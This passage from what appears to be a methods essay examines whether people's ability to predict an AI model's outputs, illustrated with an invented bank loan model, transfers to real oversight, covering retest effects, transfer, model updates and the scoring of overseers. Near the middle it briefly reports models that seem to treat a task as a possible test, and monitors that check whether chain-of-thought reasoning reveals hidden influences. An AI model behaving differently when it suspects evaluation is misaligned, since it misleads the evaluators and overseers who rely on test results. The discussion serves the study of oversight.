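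The results suggest roughly how much practice mattered. Averaged over the five methods, accuracy barely changed in the forward test but rose by about 6 points in the counterfactual test. If practice helped much in the forward test, something else must have offset the gain, such as fatigue or confusing explanations. Some participants said they had trouble retaining what they had learned from the examples. The 6-point rise in the counterfactual test could come from the explanations, the second try, or both. Prototypes, the only method with a significant gain in that test, gained just 3 or 4 points more than the average of all five.

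The remedy is a comparison group that repeats everything but sees no explanations. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* notes that researchers who evaluate training programmes often include such a group. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, a study of surgical patients, similarly used a comparison group. It applied different corrections one, two and six months after the operation because the effect of repetition changes over time.

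Suppose the bank runs this comparison with 200 officers (the figures are invented). They study 16 loan decisions and then predict the model's output for 32 new applications. The bank then randomly assigns half of them to restudy the same 16 decisions with attribution charts and the other half to restudy them without charts. Both groups study for the same length of time and then repeat the test.

| Second study period | First test | Second test | Change |
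|---|---|---|---|
| With charts | 62% | 74% | +12 points |
| Without charts | 62% | 69% | +7 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the charts' effect is 12 − 7 = 5 points. Without the second group, the estimate would have been 12 points, more than twice as large.

The method assumes that, without charts, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable, because learning the test, remembering items, fatigue and regression to the mean then affect both groups about equally. The estimate can still be imprecise when groups are small. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points with 100 officers per group and about 11 points with 16. One repeat-only group can serve as the comparison for several explanation methods tested on the same data, which limits the number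 of extra participants needed.

A comparison group is less useful if people choose which group they are in. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help in the second. Those who never asked for help show how scores change with practice alone. People's use of the AI was associated with how much they improved between the first and last phases, but since they chose how much help to ask for, the AI may not have caused the differences in improvement.

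Researchers still use the before-and-after design. Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment, for example, followed Hase and Bansal's two phases. The human participants' accuracy rose by only 2 points, so practice can't have inflated the gain by much unless the explanations lowered accuracy.

### Learning and momentary performance

Most simulation tests take place within minutes of the explanation. A high score then may reflect learning, a lasting change in what a person knows, or only momentary performance, which depends on fresh memory or on help that is still available. In the *CoAX* experiment, participants who predicted forest types well with attribution bars on screen but poorly without them showed mostly momentary performance.

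Practising with AI help can make people perform worse when they later work alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems. One group could use a chatbot for the first 12, and did worse than the control group on the last three, which everyone had to solve alone. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a 2025 randomized experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on an exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this.

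A delayed test does not always reveal more than an immediate one. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had programmed with AI help scored .41 on a quiz about their own code right after the session, while those who had worked alone scored .53. The first quiz already showed the difference because students took it without AI help. Both groups then forgot at the same rate, so the gap was the same 48 hours later.

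But people may forget what they learned from one explanation method faster than what they learned from another, and a delayed test could then reverse the methods' ranking. In an invented example, officers who study attribution charts score 80% the same afternoon and 62% two weeks later, while officers who study past cases score 74% and 68%. The charts may have made the model's behaviour so easy to follow that the officers never had to work it out, while comparing cases may have taken more effort and helped them remember more. The results of a study that ended on the first afternoon would favour the charts. None of the experiments on AI help compared explanation methods in this way, so how often this happens is unclear.

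Which ranking matters depends on the job. If an officer always has the chart in front of her, her score with it on screen matters most. If she gets one training session and then reviews the model's decisions every month, the bank should care about the delayed score. Alertness can fade faster than knowledge. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants detected 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 that came after an intervening correct task. These numbers are small, and the second comes from just six people, but testing an overseer right after an obvious failure could make her look much more vigilant than she normally is.

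*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for studying how people check claims with and without AI, suggests a first delayed test after 7 to 14 days and longer follow-ups for repeated professional use. Because an immediate test gives participants practice that can change their delayed scores, researchers randomly choose some participants in every group to skip the immediate test. Those participants' delayed scores measure what people retain without that practice, which is closer to the situation of most overseers.

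### Measuring how fast people learn

Dynamic assessment, a tradition in educational and clinical psychology, measures the practice effects that this section has so far treated as a nuisance to remove. The tester gives a test, teaches the person something or offers hints, and tests again. The tester then looks at how much the person gains, or how little help they need, because a single score doesn't distinguish people who can't learn a task from people who never had the chance to. In research on ageing, *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity* similarly treats improvement over repeated tests as a sign of how adaptable the brain still is.

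This view is appealing for oversight. A bank that replaces its loan model every few months may be better off with an officer who learns a new model in two days than with one who knows the current model perfectly but took a year to learn it. For the same reason, the bank might prefer the explanation method that helps officers learn fastest to the one with the highest final score.

The main practical difficulty is that gains are less reliable than the scores they come from. If two tests have equal spreads, the reliability of the gain is

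(average reliability of the tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them).

If two tests each have a reliability of .85 and correlate at .70, the gains from one to the other have a reliability of only .50, because subtracting the scores removes much of what is stable about a person and keeps the error from both tests. People who start low also have more room to improve. When the items repeat, a large gain may reflect only a good memory for those items, a problem that *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning* raises about studies of ageing.

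In *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, candidates' second scores on a knowledge test predicted their academic performance better than their first scores did, so a score after some practice can be more valid. But among people with the same passing score, those who had passed on the first attempt later did better than those who had needed a second, so the first result provided useful information that the final score alone did not.

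A better measure of learning speed would use many trials instead of two tests. Baer and colleagues recorded every prediction in their 20 practice trials. The group shown fully correct highlights had an average accuracy clearly above chance by the seventh trial, while the other three groups never clearly exceeded chance. Group averages are a reasonable way to compare explanations but are less informative about individuals, since an average can rise smoothly even when each person grasps the rule suddenly, at a different moment. To rank people by learning speed, a researcher would need more trials per person, and preferably several unfamiliar models, to see whether the same people learn each one quickly.

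### Following overseers for weeks

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, so they cannot show whether the effects last. Studies with multiple sessions mostly measure trust, reliance or opinions, but they show how much can change between sessions.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, at least five a week, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. Only one tutor's ratings of mastery, or how competent they felt, rose between weeks 5 and 9, despite the weekly practice. A likely reason is that the tutors rarely found out whether their comments were right or had any effect.

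In week 9, Faas and colleagues introduced a new interface and revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments. Mastery ratings then rose for seven of the eight tutors. The interface, the changed assistant and the extra weeks of experience could each have contributed. With only eight tutors and no comparison group, the researchers couldn't separate their effects, and they treated the questionnaires only as a supplement to the tutors' accounts. The ratings also don't show whether the tutors had become better at finding the assistant's mistakes.

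Dissanayake and colleagues found that the share of silent defects people resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after everyone had seen the results of their first three solutions. The feedback may have taught them to look for hidden errors, but they also had more practice with the tasks and the interface by then, and there was no group without feedback for comparison. Their confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09 on a five-point scale.

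Without a comparison group, a study can overstate losses as well as gains. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people discuss news items with a chatbot over a month. The chatbot improved their judgements by 21% on average while they used it, but by week 4 their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Because everyone used the chatbot, the study can't tell whether the fall came from dependence on it or from something else, such as boredom. Each unaided test also had only four new items, so one lucky guess could raise a person's score by 25 percentage points. Individual trajectories would therefore be nearly meaningless, though the average over 67 people is much steadier.

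Opinions also change with exposure. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they had. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a five-week experiment with 48 students, found that students adjusted their ratings of an AI teammate's helpfulness to its recent behaviour rather than staying anchored to their earlier attitudes. If either study had collected ratings only once, the results would have depended on when it did so.

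Long use of an AI system could even improve people's simulation scores while making their oversight worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, based on research on automation, that long use of AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it, such as critical thinking and the ability to recognize abnormal cases. A loan officer who has watched a model for a year may predict its outputs very well but have lost some of her ability to judge loans herself. A long study would have to measure both how well participants predict the model and how well they judge cases without it.

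### When the model changes between sessions

Unlike arithmetic, an AI system may change during a long study. Suppose the bank stops counting repayments double. An applicant who earns 4,000, repays 2,000 and has missed no payments used to score 0 and fail, but now scores 2 and gets the loan. If the update reverses the output on a fifth of the test items, an officer who could predict 90% of the old outputs will now get about 74% right (.9 × .8 + .1 × .2), even though she has forgotten nothing. A researcher who didn't know about the update would conclude that the explanation's effect had worn off.

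Researchers may well not know whether a system has changed between sessions. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines silent updates as undisclosed changes to a deployed AI system that materially affect how it behaves for users. These include changes to safety filters, a model's standing instructions or the tools it can use, so the system can behave differently even if the underlying model is the same. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services unrelated to the vision study of that name, the author repeated some runs five months later under a model name that the provider could point to a newer version, and so couldn't separate the effects of the set-up from changes over time.

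Overseers have the same difficulty at work. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a user's understanding of a system can stay based on an earlier version, so that their reliance on it is no longer justified. This can happen even when an update makes the system more accurate, because users learn over time which cases they can trust it with. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore argues that developers should keep updates compatible with users' expectations.

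People sometimes start afresh when they change models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat records from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that the way they wrote requests, which had become very uniform, grew about as varied as a new user's. But these people had chosen the new model and knew it was different. When a model changes without notice, nothing prompts people to explore again. Impressions of an AI can also carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of an AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 points higher, regardless of how accurate the AI had been.

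The simplest solution for a study that lasts several weeks is to keep the same version of the model throughout. If that is impossible, researchers can save the old version's outputs and include items from both versions in the later test, telling participants which version each item comes from. If the officer still predicts 90% of the old outputs correctly, she has retained what she learned, and her score on the new ones shows how much of it still applies. A repeat-only group also helps because it goes through the same update. But an update may not affect all explanations equally. Officers who memorized the rule that debts count double would lose more accuracy than officers who learned only that missed payments matter, even if the first group had understood the old model better.

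## Near and far transfer

An overseer's work may stop resembling her training if the bank replaces the model or begins lending to people unlike its old customers, or if she meets a kind of application she never studied. The fourth premise of the validity argument is that the ability to predict a model carries over to such cases. Psychologists call this near transfer if the new cases are similar to the old ones, and far transfer if they are very different.

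### A tumour and a fortress

Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) reports a classic set of experiments on far transfer. Participants had to help a doctor destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would leave the tumour unharmed. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet. Some participants had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time.

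In these and later experiments, about 10% of people thought of the converging rays without having read a story, and about 30% did after reading about the fortress (summarized in Pedone et al., 2001). Roughly another 50% found the solution when the researchers then hinted that they should use the story. Most people therefore had the knowledge they needed but didn't think of using it. They hadn't forgotten the story either, since Gick and Holyoak found that people could recall and apply it on request even if they had memorized it with two others.

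Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) used the hint to separate noticing that the story is relevant from applying it. Someone who solves the problem before the hint has done both, while someone who solves it afterwards has shown only that they can apply the story.

In a simulation test, every participant gets the hint, because being asked to predict the model's output for an applicant prompts her to use what she has learned about the model. A loan officer reviewing a stack of decisions gets no such prompt, so her simulation score may overstate how often she will use that knowledge at work. The gap between prompted and unprompted use is probably smaller than in the tumour experiments, because loans resemble other loans much more than armies resemble rays. But a test that prompts participants on every item can't measure that gap.

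### How situations differ

According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some researchers say that evidence for transfer is very hard to find, while others say that transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute the lack of progress to researchers comparing studies of quite different things. They propose nine dimensions for describing what a study tested.

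Three of the nine dimensions concern what people transfer. The learned skill may be a specific procedure or a general principle. The change in performance may be in speed, accuracy or how people approach a task. The memory demands depend on whether people only have to carry out what they learned or must first recall it and recognize that it applies, which Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to do. The other six dimensions concern the context, and the table applies them to someone who takes a simulation test and later oversees lending.

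| Dimension | Simulation test | Oversight at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Personal loans | Loans to small businesses |
| Place | A web page at home | A busy branch |
| Time | Minutes after the explanation | Months after the training |
| Purpose | Answering correctly in a study | Preventing wrong decisions |
| Social setting | Alone | With a manager and a waiting applicant |
| Form | A few attributes and a yes-or-no choice | Long files, phone calls and complaints |

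A situation can be near on one dimension and far on another, so "far transfer" isn't a single condition. Barnett and Ceci therefore consider it misguided to pool all far-transfer studies in a meta-analysis and estimate one effect size. An average of results for chess players in business and loan officers with a new type of customer would describe neither group. Barnett and Ceci do conclude from a century of research that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that researchers have yet to test the conditions that matter for many important questions. Anyone who wants to know whether knowledge of a loan model transfers therefore has to specify the situation in which it would be used.

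### A ladder for the loan model

Suppose an officer has studied 16 typical decisions made by the bank's formula. The formula takes income, subtracts twice the repayments, subtracts another 3 points for a missed payment, and approves scores of 1 or more. The next table lists six uses of what she learned, from least to most demanding.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. New applicants of the same kind | Someone earns 4,500, repays 1,000 and has missed no payments. The score is 2.5, so the model approves. |
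| 2. One changed feature | The same person has missed a payment. The score falls to −0.5, so the model rejects. |
| 3. An unusual population | Someone earns 20,000, repays 10,000 and has missed no payments. The score is 0, so the model rejects. |
| 4. A hidden flaw | Unprompted, the officer notices that the model rejects this person, who has 10,000 a month left, and approves someone who earns 1,000 and has no debts. |
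| 5. A successor model | The bank switches to a model with a different rule, and the officer has to predict that one. |
| 6. The same work months later | The officer does all this half a year after her training. |

The order is only a rough guide. Step 6 is far in time but may be near in every other respect. An officer who has learned the whole formula will find step 3 no harder than step 1, since she does the same subtraction with larger numbers, but an officer who learned only that missed payments lead to rejection will not be able to do step 3.

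Most existing tests are on the lowest two steps. Baer and colleagues' test of highlighted curves and Hase and Bansal's forward test are on step 1. Counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the output for an altered input, is on step 2, as is Rawshan and colleagues' task, in which participants moved a slider to reverse a classification. None of these experiments required people to find a flaw in the model without being told where to look, to predict the behavior of its successor, or to come back months later.

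A test may miss step 3 because researchers pick items at random. If 1% of applicants are high earners with heavy debts, 72% of random 32-item tests will contain none of them (.99³²). Even in a very long test, they would hardly affect the score. An officer who predicts 90% of ordinary decisions and 55% of the unusual ones would have an expected score of 89.65%, only 0.35 points below a colleague who predicts 90% of both. To tell these two apart, researchers would have to include many more unusual applicants than the bank normally sees and report the scores on them separately.

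### Readiness to learn

Bransford and Schwartz (1999) object to measuring transfer only by whether people can solve a new problem at once. They propose measuring how ready people are to learn in the new situation, which is closer to what many teachers want. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, for example, describes school superintendents who hoped that a good education would help children keep learning on their own after leaving school.

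Their proposal fits step 5 of the ladder well. Suppose the bank's new model ignores missed payments and rejects anyone who spends more than 40% of their income on repayments. The invented figures below are for two officers who predict the new model's decisions, first with no information about the model and then after seeing ten of its decisions.

| Officer | Before seeing any decisions | After ten decisions |
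|---|---|---|
| Learned all three terms of the old formula | 68% | 88% |
| Learned only that missed payments lead to rejection | 70% | 73% |

An ordinary transfer test would end after the first column and find no real difference between the officers. But the first officer knows that repayments can matter and soon works out how, while the second keeps looking at missed payments. Knowing the old formula can also lead to wrong predictions. Someone who earns 2,000 and repays 700 scored 0.6 under the formula and was rejected, but passes under the new rule because the repayments are only 35% of income. The officer who knows the formula best will be the most confident that the model rejects this person, at least until she sees a few such cases.

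This way of measuring transfer is limited for oversight, because learning quickly to predict a new model does not necessarily help a loan officer find its mistakes. She can learn the model's outputs quickly because she sees them every day, but she rarely learns which are wrong. A bad loan may take years to fail, and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid.

### Precision and generality

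Research on language models offers a way to describe how far a single explanation reaches. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, build on two measures from earlier work on yes-or-no questions. Both use only the new inputs for which the explanation lets a reader infer something about the output. Precision is the share of those inferences that turn out to be correct. Generality is the variety of the inputs, calculated as

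1 − average similarity between pairs of inputs.

If a model's output includes the explanation that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do, a reader will infer that the model would also output "yes" when asked whether starfish swim. If it outputs "no", the explanation's precision falls, even if the original answer was correct.

The two measures trade off against each other. At the bank, "the model rejects people who have missed a payment" covers many applicants but is wrong about someone who earns 6,000 and repays 500, whom the model approves with a score of 2. Adding "and who earn less than 4,000" makes the statement always correct, but it then covers fewer people. An explanation that repeated one applicant's exact figures would have perfect precision but almost no generality, so it would not help anyone with the next applicant.

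Limpijankit and colleagues tested explanations of two tasks, summarizing news articles and giving medical advice. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new inputs to which each explanation should apply, and split the explanation into separate pieces of information. Six students, three for each task, then checked which pieces appeared in the new inputs and outputs. The students did not predict any outputs, so the scores measure how well the explanations fit the outputs, and the method assumes what a reader would infer.

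| Task | Kind of explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | .52 | .81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | .49 | .89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | .20 | .51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | .26 | .59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that need a skill than on tasks that need knowledge. The difference in precision is large, and it appeared again when they automated the checking and added two more models. The difference in generality is less informative, because they had told the model to explain its summaries abstractly and its medical advice in terms of the patient's details. The method was also less reliable on the medical task, where GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% on the news task.

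The precision scores are also not compared with what people would expect without an explanation. For example, one explanation of a summary might be that it should include the key event. A reader could predict this of almost any news summary, so this explanation would raise precision while giving little information about this particular model.

Generality depends on how much the new inputs differ from one another, not on how far they are from what people already know. A set of loan applications can be varied even if every application in it is ordinary. A model may also give very different answers to similar inputs. In one of Limpijankit and colleagues' examples, a user reports chest pain during exercise, and the model might suggest a longer warm-up. If the user adds that they recently started taking a supplement high in caffeine, the model might advise them to stop taking it. An explanation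 of the first answer would do little to help people predict the second.

### People as predictors

Few studies of language models' explanations have people make the predictions. Hong and Roth did, and their 28 participants gained 2 points overall, but the gain varied widely depending on how the researchers altered the questions. Each row of the table is based on 100 questions.

| Change to the original question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
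|---|---|---|
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| New version by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New version by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New version by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A word such as "all" changed to "some" | 82% | 84% |

The kind of change made a difference of up to 46 points, compared with at most 6 for the explanations. With 100 questions per row, even a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher could therefore make people look good or bad at predicting the same model by choosing different kinds of change.

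Many participants wrote that they expected the model to repeat its previous answer. This works well after a small change of wording, but it probably also explains why they did worse than guessing when the new question reversed an assumption. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the new question, but they provided no rule when the question changed a condition they had not mentioned. One participant wrote that the explanation had assumed that "all conditions align", and couldn't tell what the model would answer now that a condition had changed. Explanations were least useful in these cases, which resemble far transfer.

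Two language models that did the same task on a larger set of questions gained 15 to 32 points on average, far more than people did. A language model's high score therefore doesn't show that people would benefit as much from the same explanation. People may also like an explanation that doesn't help them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, report that an earlier study found no correlation between how convincing people found such explanations and how well the explanations supported prediction.

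### Language models as predictors

Mayne and colleagues, who used only language models as predictors, deliberately kept their test items near. They took pairs of similar records from real datasets, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two features. They avoided distant items because those test other knowledge. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, a reader can't predict whether it thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill without knowing what it believes about dollar bills. In Messick's terms, near items reduce construct-irrelevant variance, but a test with only near items underrepresents the construct.

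They also measured the effect of greater distance for one model, changing up to five features. As more features changed, the model's explanations closed a steadily smaller share of the prediction gap. This is the most direct evidence that explanations become less useful with distance, though an ordinary record with five changed features is still far from a new population or a hidden flaw.

The predictors learned from the explanations partly to expect less change. When the model had kept its answer, the five predictors wrongly expected a different one in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from another company's model that had given the same answer, 88% to 95% of the gain remained, so most of the benefit came from reading any sensible justification of the answer. They take the rest as evidence that models have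 some private knowledge of their own reasoning, which it may be.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with different material. A language model, the predictor, read a passage, another model's answer to a question about it, and an explanation. It then predicted that model's answer to a second question about the passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting two other models.

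Three quarters of the gain carried over to a different model, probably because the reasoning contained information about the passage, which helps with any model that answers well. The result is therefore weaker evidence for step 5 of the ladder than it appears. Similarly, an officer who has learned mostly about lending from a model's explanations will predict its successor's sensible decisions, but she will have no advantage in predicting the odd ones, which are the ones the bank needs her to predict.

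An average gain can also hide explanations that mislead. All five predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again, and would have missed that the victims' sex made a difference. The researchers' summary of the study gives a milder example of the same inference, which overseers rely on when they check for discrimination. If a model's explanation is that it ignores gender when assessing job applicants, an observer will expect the same decision for a man and a woman with equal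 records.

Mayne and colleagues also saw rare signs that a model was treating the task as a possible test. This could distort future evaluations if such models behave differently in actual use.

### From planted problems to natural ones

Researchers often test explanations on problems they planted themselves, because they then know the right answer. Two recent studies, in which language models made the predictions, show that success on planted problems can carry over poorly to other problems.

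In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained language models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers. In one version, they added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and rewarded reasoning that revealed whether the cue had made a difference. This raised a monitoring model's score at detecting the influence of such cues by 35 points. Training for ordinary variations of a question instead raised accuracy by only 2 points. The improvement on cues that recommend an answer also did not carry over to cues that argue against one, although the two are very similar to a human reader.

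*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) searched for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent read 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts, picked out unexpected ones, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses, one model's answer was wrong about a short program, giving its output as numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the agent changed the misleading names of the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

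Another language model, with access to one of three tools that translate a model's internal calculations into words or labelled concepts, then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Such tools had helped researchers uncover habits that others had deliberately trained into models, but none of the three improved predictions about natural behaviour. The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them.

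Supporters of such tools can object that their real use is to suggest causes nobody has thought of, whereas this test supplied the suspected cause. The tumour experiments drew the same distinction between noticing and applying. Karvonen and colleagues reply that in the four published cases they examined where a tool had suggested a cause, a language model could have guessed it from a description of the behaviour. Four cases are few, but supporters are left without a clear example of this use.

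### Whether oversight is far transfer

Oversight probably requires far transfer. The cases in which an overseer matters most are rare and unusual, and she has to recognize them without a prompt, often long after her training. Developers also tend to fix the errors they know about, so the ones left for her to find will mostly be errors that nobody thought to test for. If this is right, her score on ordinary applicants is weak evidence of how well she will do as an overseer.

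The opposing view is that distance depends on what people practise and what researchers test. Researchers can choose unusual items for both. If officers study high earners with heavy debts, testing them on more such applicants measures near transfer. Many errors also involve ordinary cases. An applicant who scores 0.9, just below the limit, and would have repaid looks like hundreds of others. Researchers can also search for strange cases. Karvonen and colleagues' agent found thousands of unexpected behaviours for about one or two dollars each. A bank could run a similar search by testing its model on invented applicants and collecting the decisions that surprise its officers.

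The second view is right about errors that someone can describe in advance, and researchers have little excuse for testing only typical cases when they could also test for these. It doesn't help with errors that no search has found. Karvonen and colleagues face this problem with their own test, since anyone who can run the model can try an edit instead of predicting its effect. They defend the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They argue that a tool that fails on questions with known answers is unlikely to deserve trust on questions like these. Success is weaker evidence, because its value depends on how much the two kinds of question have in common.

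People who fail the easier, ordinary items may still succeed on harder ones. The bank's engineer couldn't predict ordinary decisions by a forest of 100 trees, yet she foresaw that it would mishandle very high incomes. Testing the same people on both kinds of item would provide direct evidence, but so far researchers have mostly used only the ordinary kind.

Better test items also can't remove the hint, because a participant asked to predict the model's output knows which case to consider and what question to answer about it, however unusual the applicant is. To find out whether she would have noticed the case herself, researchers would have to give her a set of finished decisions and let her look for the wrong ones, which would measure oversight itself.

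## How to measure success at oversight

Researchers who ask someone to find the wrong decisions in a finished set must also decide how to score her performance. The fifth premise of the validity argument is that people with higher simulation scores are better at oversight, and testing it requires a valid measure of oversight. If the measure is poor, neither a high nor a low correlation between simulation and oversight scores would be strong evidence about the premise.

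### Errors caught and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed describing oversight with signal detection theory, which treats a decision as an attempt to tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is an AI error, which the overseer detects by rejecting the output. The theory uses two rates: H, the share of incorrect outputs she rejects, and F, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs she rejects. Both are necessary because someone who rejects every output catches every error.

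Two further measures combine these rates. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias (c) measures how much evidence of an error she needs before she rejects an output.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. An overseer who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive c means she leans towards accepting outputs.

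Suppose two loan officers review the same 100 decisions by the bank's model, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Suspicious officer | Trusting officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 | 15 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 8 | 1 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 72 | 79 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Error-catching rate | 60% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1.25% |
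| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.51 | 1.46 |

The officers are equally accurate and almost equally good at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, but one catches more than twice as many errors. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong,

accuracy = eH + (1 − e)(1 − F),

so a fall in false alarms can hide a large fall in errors caught. An officer who accepted all 100 decisions without reading them would score 80%, only 4 points less than either of these two.

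The bank could help the trusting officer by telling her to reject more decisions. The same advice wouldn't help an officer with low sensitivity, who would reject more correct decisions along with the wrong ones.

AI tools can change people's response bias without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those of people without AI, but they needed less evidence to decide the theme was present. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their response bias was no different. Participants were looking for a theme rather than for AI errors, so the results don't show how many errors people would catch as overseers.

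### Assistance that barely changed accuracy

The most extensive evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research with researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. They judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each item in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

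People worked either without help or with up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, shown in random order with short reasons but no confidence levels. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The table converts the results to 100 items.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
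|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, people right | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Sonnet wrong, people wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Sonnet right, people right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Sonnet right, people wrong | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| People right in total | 62.5 | 61.7 |

With help, people corrected 5.6 fewer of Sonnet's errors per 100 items, but they made 4.8 fewer mistakes on items Sonnet got right.

In a third condition, Gemini split each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose to 64.5%.

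One can estimate sensitivity (d′) by counting a person's correct answer as a hit when the model was wrong, and a person's wrong answer as a false alarm when the model was right. d′ fell from about 0.38 to 0.15 with Sonnet's help but hardly changed with Gemini's (0.41 and 0.45). Gemini's help seems mainly to have made people more likely to agree with it, while Sonnet's seems to have also made them worse at telling its errors from its correct answers. These estimates are rough because they pool very different tasks, some with more than two possible answers.

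The study tested error-catching only indirectly, because participants answered the questions themselves and those without help never saw a model's answer. The 36.7% is therefore how often people's own answers would have corrected Sonnet. The researchers recruited people for each condition separately and could not establish that assignment was random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

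Still, the drop was large with both kinds of help, and it affected items where a mistake could be dangerous. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, while accuracy on safe plans rose. On the deception items where Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also suggested the right one, people who chose one of its suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time.

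Shi and colleagues found that scoring details could have reversed their conclusions. In early data for one set of factual questions, each question had about seven answers from people working without help but only about three from people with help. The most common answer in a larger group is more often right, so the group without help looked better than it was. The team removed the extra answers.

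AI assistance can also increase correct rejections. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 points, and correct rejections rose by 33 points in one category of serious errors. But the reviewers were looking for faults in legal filings, so the results don't show how many of the assistant's own mistakes they caught.

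### Answering when one knows and deferring otherwise

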